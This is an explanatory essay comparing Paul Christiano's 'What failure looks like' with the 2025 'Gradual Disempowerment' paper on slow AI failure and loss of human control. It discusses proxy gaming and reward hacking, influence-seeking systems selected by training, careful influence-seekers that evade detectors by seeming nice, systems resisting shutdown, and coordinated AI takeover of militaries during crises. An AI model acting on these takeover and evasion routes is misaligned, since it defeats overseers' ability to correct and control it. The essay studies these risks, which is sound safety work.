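# Slow AI failure stories: from influence-seeking systems (2019) to institutional incentives (2025)

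## The two accounts and the words needed to compare them

Slow AI failure stories describe how people could lose control over the future through many steps over years, with no single moment at which an AI system seizes power. AI risk researchers offer them as an alternative to an older picture, in which one machine far cleverer than its makers turns against them or carries out a badly chosen goal. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an example of the older picture. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

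Two texts, written almost six years apart, give well-known accounts of slow AI failure. They agree on much of how the loss of human control would look to the people living through it, but differ on whether anything has to be wrong with the AI systems themselves for it to happen.

### A forum post and a conference paper

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who work on AI risk. The post drew more than fifty comments, and several matter as much as the post itself because Christiano used his replies to clarify what he meant. He thinks AI failure will probably not look like the caricature of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He grants, though, that his expectations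 move back towards that caricature if AI progress is fast enough.

Christiano's alternative has two parts. In the first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure over short periods, but helps much less with other goals. Companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measures that gradually diverge from what anyone wanted, until human reasoning has little effect on society's direction. In the second, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems make themselves useful while that serves their aim, and then many stop cooperating at about the same time, probably during a war or another crisis. He adds that people could also lose control without any visible break, as when military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

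Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that readers would miss that the story ends with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He also conceded that the whimper might look brief to an outside observer, with perhaps a year or so between things going badly wrong and an open takeover. In his account, "slow" describes a process with many stages at which people could still have acted, not necessarily one that lasts decades.

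Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the other text, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as a 19-page preprint on 28 January 2025. A version appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results. Neither this paper nor Christiano's post contains an experiment, so readers have to judge both by whether each step of the argument follows and whether its assumptions are likely to hold.

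Kulveit and his co-authors start from institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people can steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them could run without human work and thought. AI then offers a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, and organisations that keep humans in those roles lose ground to organisations that do not. The paper's lay summary gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits. Such a state has little reason to make sure that its citizens are represented, since it no longer depends on their labour. Trouble in one area then spreads to the others, because companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors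 think the loss of human influence could become permanent and could end in extinction, since keeping humans flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) also contrasts its account with sudden takeover, but it includes more in that category than Christiano did. It says that most AI risk scenarios involve either a jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems, and it claims to need neither. Christiano's "bang" comes close to such a betrayal, so the 2025 account also contrasts with half of his 2019 post.

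Kulveit commented on that post when it was new, offering some reasons for "careful optimism". One was that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and a complex model of the world, in which case the proxies could capture more of what people care about than Christiano feared. He added "I don't know" to this suggestion. By 2025 he was defending a pessimistic conclusion with a different argument.

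### Five terms, and a second meaning of "aligned"

A *principal* is the person or body that someone else acts for. A woman who hires an estate agent to sell her house is the agent's principal. An AI system's principal might be a person asking it a question, a company that uses it to run billing, or a government department.

Christiano uses his term *intent alignment* narrowly. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that their employer wants them is still aligned. The definition requires effort on the operator's behalf but not competence, and it doesn't consider the effects on anyone else. An estate agent who works hard to get the seller a high price is aligned with the seller, whatever this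 does to the buyer.

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for what people want. Reported crime is one of Christiano's examples. A police chief whose job depends on that figure can lower it by preventing burglaries, or by making burglaries so tedious to report that victims give up.

A *threat model* is a causal account of how a harm would come about, precise enough to show what would prevent it. "A burglar could climb onto the shed and open the bathroom window" is a threat model because the owner can see that a window lock would help, while "This house is not safe" is only a worry. This test is useful for slow failure stories because they can be vivid without showing how to prevent the failure.

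*Disempowerment* means losing influence over what happens, and it may be painless at first. The founder of a family firm may keep her income and title long after the managers have stopped needing her agreement for anything. In the 2025 paper, the term means a lasting loss of influence by humanity as a whole. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave his own explanation of why such a loss might last. He compared a world that has handed its work to AI systems to one that has taken on 100 billion employees. He said that at some point people cannot reverse the change, because almost everyone who does anything, in a loose sense of "everyone", does not want them to.

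The two texts apply the word "aligned" to different things. Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to help its principal. Kulveit and his co-authors also apply the word to institutions, meaning that an institution tends to serve human interests, whether or not anyone in it intends that. For example, a mining company may keep the local clinic open only because it needs healthy miners. The company is then aligned with the miners' interest in medical care for as long as it needs miners. If machines replace them, the company no longer has that reason to keep the clinic open, even though nobody there has changed their mind.

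In *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), a summary of the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cody Fenwick makes a rough assessment of whether today's institutions are aligned in this sense. Societies wage wars and pollute, but over the long run the human population has grown, become richer and lived longer. This record supports calling institutions "roughly aligned", but nothing stronger. It also doesn't show that dependence on human labour caused these gains, and the 2025 argument relies more on that causal claim than on the gains themselves.

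### "If we fail" and "not sufficient"

Christiano calls his two problems the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and that condition applies to everything he describes. Wei Dai replied to the post with five other ways that things could go badly. Christiano treated two of them, a surplus of computing hardware and economies that merge under a single AI, as factors that would make his own problems worse. He classed the other three as different problems, not related to intent alignment as such: AI-driven propaganda that leaves people effectively insane, badly conceived utopias, and values locked in too early. He said that he was only trying to clarify what happens if intent alignment goes unsolved.

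Kulveit and his co-authors write in the lay summary that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to stop gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Fenwick makes the same point in terms of behaviour, writing that the AI systems in these scenarios follow human directions and do not deceive anyone.

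Taken literally, the two statements do not conflict. Christiano describes worlds in which alignment fails. The 2025 paper claims that a similar loss could happen in worlds where alignment succeeds, at least for each system taken separately. Researchers call this single-single alignment, which means aligning one AI system with one principal, leaving aside interactions between such pairs. A person could accept both claims and be more worried than someone who accepts only one.

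The main disagreement is over how much safety alignment provides. In his 2019 comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he suggested that aligned systems could help with the problems he had set aside. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people could reach that outcome, with AI systems that do what their principals ask, and still lose control in the following years. For example, a thousand company boards could each ask an AI system to cut costs, and even if every system did so faithfully, the combined effect could weaken human control.

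The two accounts explain lock-in differently, though readers have tended to treat them as one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, presents the 2025 paper as "further grounding" for Christiano's whimper. The resemblance is strong, since both describe people who grow richer for a while as their decisions count for less. But in a later clarification, which a commenter copied under the original post, Christiano regards the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and he thinks such power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in. The 2025 paper tries to explain lock-in without it. If that explanation is right, preventing misaligned power-seeking may not be enough to prevent a similar outcome.

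The two accounts overlap more than their slogans suggest. Both involve proxies: Fenwick expects the systems in the 2025 scenarios to advance measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people, a claim that would fit in the 2019 post. The accounts also differ in whose wishes they refer to. The 2025 lay summary mentions "designers' intentions", while Christiano's definition concerns what an operator wants. The company that builds a model and the company that uses it may want different things, so a system could satisfy the builder while failing the user. Calling the AI systems in the 2025 story aligned therefore requires specifying whom they are aligned with.

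### Where the accounts come from

The idea of a slow loss is older than both texts. In 2002 Bostrom divided existential disasters, those that end or permanently cripple humanity's potential, into four kinds. In one of them, the "whimper", a future civilisation drifts gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared. He thought the most likely cause was evolutionary pressure that erodes values. He put badly programmed superintelligence in two other categories, sudden "bangs" and futures stuck with a narrow set of goals. Christiano brought misaligned AI into the slow story in 2019, remarking that none of his concerns were new. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published by the mathematician Andrew Critch on 31 March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI and no single human or machine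 agent is the cause. Risk taxonomies and related papers by Critch, Stuart Russell, Dan Hendrycks and Atoosa Kasirzadeh followed in 2023 and 2024. The paper by Kulveit and his co-authors and *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, appeared in 2025. On this reading, the Kulveit paper is in one respect closer to Bostrom than to Christiano, because competition does the damage and no machine needs to have the wrong goal.

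### Motivations, oversight and competition

How far apart the two accounts are depends on three things. The first is what the AI systems are trying to do. Christiano's "bang" requires systems that pursue influence, while the 2025 paper says its account requires no coordinated power-seeking. But systems that faithfully serve competing companies and states might not behave very differently from systems that want power for themselves.

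Another is oversight, meaning people's ability to see what is happening and correct it. Christiano expects the world to become too complicated for unaided human judgement, and expects manipulation to hide much of what people could otherwise still see. Kulveit and his co-authors are more concerned that the institutions people would use to respond are themselves under pressure to rely less on people.

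In the 2025 paper, those who refuse to replace humans lose out to competitors who replace them. Christiano also expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, but his influence-seeking systems could arise from training even without competitive pressure.

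## How optimising what can be measured erodes control

The "whimper" in Christiano's *What failure looks like* starts from a difference between two kinds of task. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether doing so would help create the kind of society he wants, she has no quick result to check her attempts against. Christiano argues that she can't do this by trial and error and has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well.

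In Christiano's other examples, it is easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life, and easier to make them richer on paper than to increase their effective control over resources. Institutions already lean towards the measurable goal. He expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets people test a huge number of strategies against any measure they can write down. This can matter even if human reasoning gets no worse, because it may still count for less compared with reasoning that has improved through trial and error.

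### From proxies to failed repairs

People try to direct this new power by building proxies for what they care about. Christiano describes four cases in which the proxy works at first and later comes apart from its purpose:

- Profit stands in for the value that corporations deliver to consumers. Eventually corporations make their profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
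- Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to change the world with the proceeds. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have had an impact.
- Police forces drive down complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. Eventually they do so by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the laws achieve this by weakening people's ability to perceive problems at all.

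The investors keep their wealth but lose the ability to do anything with it, which is why Christiano treats this as a story about control and not about living standards. The police and legislation cases are worse in one respect, because people would rely on complaints and public debate to find out that a proxy had failed.

For a while people can repair the damage. A city that catches officers discouraging complaints might survey crime victims or ban the practice. Christiano thinks this works until the whole system becomes too complicated for people to reason about directly. After that, the people making repairs also depend on trial and error, so they need a measure of success, such as the number of scandals per year, which is another proxy. Large-scale reforms eventually run into opposition from what he calls "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

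He doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will sense a problem, and populist movements may push for reform without knowing what to change. Educated people will disagree in good faith, because incomes really will be rising and the forces involved will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

### A police force with ten units of staff time

Christiano doesn't explain in detail why a proxy that has worked well should start to do harm, but a small model helps explain it. In it, a police force has ten units of staff time. It spends *a* units on work that improves its published crime figures and *b* units on work that the figures don't measure, such as taking complaints seriously, so *a* + *b* cannot exceed 10. The proxy measures only *a*, while the true value of the force's work is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each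 extra unit of either kind of work therefore adds less value than the one before, and having almost none of either is disastrous.

| Stage | *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with six units idle | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| No idle time left | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Time moves from *b* to *a* | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the force can raise *a* by using idle time, without reducing *b*, so true value rises with the proxy. At (8, 2) the idle time runs out, and any further increase in *a* has to come out of *b*. A small transfer at that point adds value at a rate of 1/8 per unit and removes it at a rate of 1/2. By (9.9, 0.1) the gain is about 0.1 per unit and the loss is 10. True value falls below its starting level once *a* passes roughly 9.58. The force never reaches the best use of the ten units, (5, 5), which is worth 3.22.

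The later loss is hard to notice because the early gains are real. A mayor who compared the crime figures with an honest assessment of policing while *a* rose from 2 to 8 would see both improve together and have good reason to trust the figures. But the force had time to spare during that period, so the match is little evidence of what happens when it has none. The harmful stretch is also easy to overlook on a chart of the proxy, because the rise from 8 to 9.9 looks like a modest continuation of the same success.

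Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity, whose numbers influence officers' promotion and pay. Clarke writes that it made cities much safer at first but led to widespread under-reporting of crime, and to officers targeting people of the same race and age as known offenders. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at around 40%. Even a 40% fall is a big improvement, but departments introduced other successful initiatives alongside CompStat. Clarke therefore thinks it plausible that the pressure to improve the numbers made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, though the two figures alone can't settle this.

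### When a proxy is bound to fail

The police model uses convenient numbers, so it shows only that a proxy *can* fail in this way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it must. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

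One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

The guarantee of harm needs two conditions, because a low level of an attribute isn't always a disaster. One is *compactness*, which means that for any level of value, the states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The other is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given compactness, optimising the proxy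 ends at or below any chosen level of value, however terrible, if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this result is too weak because the floor may not be low. The police model is compact, but suppose a law requires the force to spend at least 0.5 units on work that the figures miss. The force then ends at (9.5, 0.5) with a true value of 1.56, which is better than where it started. Neth also objects that compactness is too strong a condition, because it rules out any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those measures too. Scoring the police force by *a* × *b* instead of by logarithms gives 4 at the start, 16 at (8, 2) and 0.99 at (9.9, 0.1). The score still rises and then falls, although it can't go below zero.

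Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable state always keeps some unmentioned feature above its floor, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today, so maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have. The police force example satisfies both conditions with a legal minimum of 0.1 units, but only Minimal Balance with a minimum of 0.5.

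Actual Balance seems the right condition for judging Christiano's story because people can look for cases that meet it. They need to ask whether institutions neglect anything that is in reasonable supply now and whose collapse no amount of measured success could make up for. Citizens' ability to find out what their police and legislators are doing is a plausible candidate. But Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, concern the long run and don't show how soon the loss would happen.

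*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) connects the loss to how capable the AI system is. It studies an agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The agent's performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about the world or its designer's wishes. Under the paper's conditions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent agent is fairly safe, since a coding agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software, for example, would struggle to get any of them accepted. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount even produces valuable results.

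Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of *reward hacking*, where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. This is reassuring about those systems but less so about far more capable ones, for the same reason that the mayor's good record at (8, 2) is little evidence about (9.9, 0.1). However, the paper's result applies to an objective that nobody changes, whereas people in Christiano's story keep adjusting theirs.

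### Whether repair can keep up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a person who can correct the robot at regular intervals by giving it a new proxy or switching it off. If the robot is free to waste resources, the best the person can guarantee is the starting point, and only by switching the robot off immediately. If the robot reduces an unmentioned attribute only to gain more of a mentioned one, the person can make steady progress by always choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the police model, a mayor who sees the force reach (8, 2) would start rewarding *b*, and the force would move towards (5, 5).

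This guarantee holds only if the robot does not change the world too quickly for the person to react and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. Neth adds that the mayor would need to measure *b* and know how much it matters, but people use proxies because such things are hard to measure. A more modest policy is to stop optimising whenever things get worse overall. Neth considers this plausible for public policy, but it still requires people to know that things are getting worse. The effects of optimising may be delayed, and a decline may be due to a recession or a natural disaster instead.

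Christiano's pessimism about repair therefore amounts to a prediction that these conditions will fail as the world speeds up and becomes harder to understand. The mathematics shows why the conditions matter but doesn't establish that prediction. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, somewhat expected even Part I to be solved by default, because people could use increasingly capable AI to strengthen their own reasoning.

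### Why people might not turn back

A failed proxy causes permanent loss only if people can't abandon it. Clarke observes that AI systems don't directly cause human extinction in Part I, so the scenario counts as an existential risk only if the world gets stuck on a worse path. He gives five reasons why it might.

A police chief who knows that the crime figures mislead would still damage her career by ignoring them, and a company that gives up a profitable AI system loses business to competitors that keep theirs. People who profit from these systems also lobby against restricting them. Defenders of the status quo can point to rising numbers, while critics may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be. Society also comes to depend on the systems. If AI does most medical and legal work, people will probably close many medical and law schools, and then lack the skills to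 take the work back. The AI systems may also resist changes that would lower their scores. Shah thought dependency and resistance by the AI systems explained most of the risk of getting stuck.

Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and Māori were at first better off economically. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The case shows how early gains can make a loss of control hard to refuse. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because the British were people with their own aims, and the outcome had little to do with a badly chosen measure of Māori welfare.

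Clarke leaves open how bad the final state would be. At one extreme, humans slowly go extinct as AI systems become vastly more powerful than they are. At the other, people lead fairly worthwhile lives because they corrected the proxies along the way, and the proxies ended up capturing much of what they value. He also worries that something like Part I could happen even if developers solved intent alignment, but doesn't pursue the idea.

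### What Part I claims about the AI systems

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano says he thinks developers can probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, so the systems in Part I need not be crude machines that harm people to maximise a number. Developers might, for instance, train systems to take actions that should lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after society had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding complicated facts that are beyond human comprehension. He has in mind a world where people made serious efforts at safety and fell short.

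One commenter replied that Christiano himself had written about systems that tamper with the camera, since faking a good video can be much easier than making the world good. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through stages where a weaker AI system could spot the early signs, so training would discourage those routes. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. His answer is reasonable for overt sabotage, but it helps less with the police force in the model, which could reach (9.9, 0.1) without tampering with a camera.

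The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first read Part I as a story about narrow, non-agentic AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task and make no wider plans. He objected that such systems couldn't do what the story requires. To keep surveys from exposing police failures, a system would have to anticipate opposition and reason about many things nobody had measured. He argued that a system capable of this could also learn to pursue vaguely stated goals. If it deceived people or resisted correction, it would be a familiar misaligned agent rather than a new kind of risk.

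Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, or tools from agents. The systems in Part I understand the world in detail. It is the developers who rely on trial and error, because they can't see what a system is doing internally and so choose between systems by the results they can measure. Ngo then added a note that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his argument.

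They still disagreed about what a system learns when developers train it on short tasks and then give it long ones. Ngo expected training on a wide range of instructions to produce systems that try to follow instructions, without particularly favouring what is measurable. Christiano thought a system might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. The difference may never show on a ten-minute task, but a system that runs a police force for ten years and aims for high ratings has a reason to influence the people who give them. Part I's argument would be much weaker if Ngo were right.

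Clarke shows that the behaviour of a system that does pursue a measure depends on how general the system is and how far ahead it looks. An AI police service that tries only to minimise complaints by the end of the day has no reason to run a long advertising campaign to persuade citizens that complaining is pointless, but it might still offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with a longer horizon could gain influence for the sake of its score by dividing its opponents, cutting the funding for research into better objectives, or undermining the leaders of a reform movement. Christiano sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

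## How influence-seeking systems could be selected and entrenched

Part II of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that have stopped pursuing the proxy, or never pursued it. Christiano calls them influence-seeking, meaning that their behaviour tends to expand their control over resources and decisions, whatever their final goals. His everyday examples are living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such behaviour tends to spread through any large system that contains it, unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back.

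### Why training might favour influence-seekers

Machine learning is a search through *policies*, meaning ways of deciding what to do in each situation. Developers start with a model that performs badly, repeatedly make small changes to it, and keep the changes that raise its score. Christiano expects this search to reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. If such a policy seeks influence, it has reason to do well in training, because developers deploy the models that score well. Its score may then look just like that of a policy that simply tries to do the job.

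Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, makes the same point using the example of a model whose long-term goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If the model is competent, it will probably behave in whatever way gives it a lot of influence once deployed, because influence leads to more paperclips. We can predict that training will favour the model without working out its exact actions.

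In a more familiar argument, developers give a system a goal and the system works out that power would help achieve it. When the commenter John Maxwell questioned this argument, Christiano replied that he was mostly worried that influence-seeking would first arise by chance and that selection during training would then favour it. An objection to the familiar argument therefore doesn't automatically refute his.

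Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking systems. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But developers modify successful policies gradually, so they may get a system that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. Even then, a sophisticated system with an imperfect idea of its goal could improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried seriously to prevent it.

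### From 5% to a majority in eight rounds

Christiano gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how a small minority of influence-seekers could become the majority. Suppose they make up 5% of deployed AI systems, and each round of retraining and redeployment multiplies their ratio to other systems by 1.5. That ratio starts at 5/95, so after *n* rounds it is (5/95) × 1.5ⁿ. It reaches 0.90 after seven rounds and 1.35 after eight, so influence-seekers become the majority in round eight.

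If a detector removes a fraction *d* of the influence-seekers each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − *d*) each time, so it falls only if *d* is more than a third.

| Round | Share with no detector | Detector removes 30% | Detector removes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 57.4% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 87.2% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

If a detector catches 30% of the influence-seekers each round, they still become the majority, but not until round 61. A detector that catches 40% steadily reduces their share. If the detector also mistakenly removes 10% of the harmless systems each round, the catch rate needed to reduce the influence-seekers' share rises to more than 40%.

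Most of this depends on the figure of 1.5, which Christiano's argument about training doesn't establish. If influence-seekers only score as well as other systems, the factor is 1 and their share stays at 5%. Their share grows only if they have a further advantage, and Christiano suggests they would find one outside training, where a complex world offers many ways to gain influence. The factor could also be less than 1. Kulveit suggested in his 2019 comment that influence-seeking might take more computation than just doing the task, so developers who optimise for low running costs might partly suppress it. He wasn't sure whether this would still work for much more capable systems.

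### Why niceness is hard to test for

Christiano argues that if people try to counter influence-seeking by giving more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. A careless test for these traits can make things worse, because influence-seekers would work hard to exploit whatever standard it applied.

This could happen even if no system ever changes its behaviour. Suppose that nine in ten of the original influence-seekers are clumsy and the rest are careful, and that the detector removes 60% of the clumsy ones each round but only 10% of the careful ones. At first it catches 55% of all influence-seekers, well over the required third. Their share falls from 5% to 2.3% after three rounds, and the developers might reasonably think they have the problem under control. But by then more than half of the remaining influence-seekers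 are careful. The influence-seekers' total share is back above 5% by round eight and passes half in round 18.

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". He argues that they work only while the suppressor has an epistemic advantage, meaning it can learn or infer things that the influence-seeker can't anticipate. Tax inspectors have this kind of advantage if they can see bank records that a tax evader doesn't know they can see. People would eventually lose this advantage over AI systems more sophisticated than they are, and would have to automate the inspection. But if developers use machine learning to build the inspectors, training could select for influence-seeking in them too.

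Christiano thinks the same thing could happen without current training methods, for example if engineers used trial and error to design better automated companies, or if the reasoning were spread across an economy of interacting agents. But he thinks developers may reduce the risk by avoiding *end-to-end optimisation*, which means training a whole system on its final results without controlling the steps in between. Avoiding it would help people understand more of the reasoning that emerged.

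### How human control would end

While it suits them to be useful, influence-seeking systems earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that more people will consult them. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. Christiano thinks people will generally understand the danger but struggle to say how large it is, and that precautions may be expensive, so people may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

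As long as society can recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time, a system that rebels can expect to lose its influence. Once society can no longer recover, the system may be able to keep what it takes, so continued cooperation may no longer be its best option. A likely time for such a failure is during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. A few systems fail in response to a local shock and make it worse, which pushes other systems into conditions their training didn't cover, and people acting out of fear cause further failures.

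Someone living through this might see it as like any other breakdown of a complicated system. Christiano thinks the main difference from an ordinary accident is that influence-seeking systems too sophisticated for people to get rid of would remain afterwards.

Leaders could also lose control without any visible destruction, through the institutions that carry out their orders. As armies and government departments automate, leaders' authority comes to depend on systems that nobody fully understands. If leaders found that the army had ignored an order, they would presumably panic and try to regain control, but they would have to act through other automated institutions, which might ignore them too.

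Ngo reread the post about a year later, hoping to quote its examples of influence-seeking, and found them too vague. He couldn't tell from them what the automated systems would be doing, whether the systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how closely they would have to cooperate, so he lowered his confidence in the scenario. Shah agreed that the post had little concrete detail, but still thought Part II was a good abstract description of what he was trying to prevent.

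### Would influential systems want a catastrophe?

Ngo had already raised a more specific objection in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they can be expected to police each other and make society more robust. He compared them to world leaders. Humanity might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make this likely, because the leaders have no way to coordinate it or to bind each other afterwards.

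Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be the faster or safer route to more influence. The systems might expect people to organise and take back what they had lost. The systems might also be able to seize human property in the confusion, or people might give them more power in the hope that they would deal with the emergency. He pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. He thought the main reason today's leaders don't launch simultaneous coups is that they can't see what they would gain.

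Suppose a system controls 10% of the world's resources and expects a catastrophe to leave it with either 25% or nothing, with equal probability. The gamble would leave it with 12.5% on average, so a system that cares only about the average would take it, while a cautious one would probably keep its 10%. But if the system expects people to take back half of what it has, doing nothing would leave it with only 5%, and even a fairly cautious system might gamble. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest while influential systems expect to keep what they have. A credible plan to rein them in gives them a reason to act first.

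Ngo replied that the main issue was whether enough systems could coordinate to cause a catastrophe while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When Wei Dai pressed him, he said he mostly doubted that things would go badly *in this way*. He thought the systems would probably reach the necessary threshold if alignment remained unsolved, but was very uncertain. Wei Dai answered that systems which expected to gain control of nearly everything anyway might never need a catastrophe, and that their gaining control without one would be almost as bad.

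Shulman's complaint about military force led to a disagreement with Christiano about how much to emphasise it. Shulman had read a Vox article that presented Christiano's scenarios as human irrelevance and social breakdown, with AI systems that are good at persuading people. Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood "influence", since control of the military was one of his central examples, but he still didn't want to put robot armies at the centre of the story. He thought failure would probably come well before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a clean war. Readers who pictured such a war might think political unity would solve the problem, when it would only buy time.

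Shulman answered that AI systems would end up in control of coercive force by either route. His point challenges gentler versions of slow failure, because a population that has lost its influence but still commands a loyal army can, in principle, take it back. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that the AI systems would need an army, since they might gain control mostly by manipulation and use people to do any fighting.

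Shulman also doubted that people would remain in partial control for long. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost that ability would go on to lose nearly everything. The only stable mixture he could imagine was one in which AI systems ruled some countries and people kept control of the AI systems and robot armies in others.

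### The case against assuming that AI systems want power

Christiano fears influence-seeking partly because many different goals lead to it. This is close to what philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that things like power, money and survival are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who rely on this idea need a much stronger claim than the one they usually defend. They need to show that agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power would help agents achieve their goals or that many agents would pursue some of it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness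 and the law.

He applies the same test to a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which many people cite as support for instrumental convergence. In a simplified version, an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and go to either of two rooms. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. In four of them, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so most assignments favour staying on.

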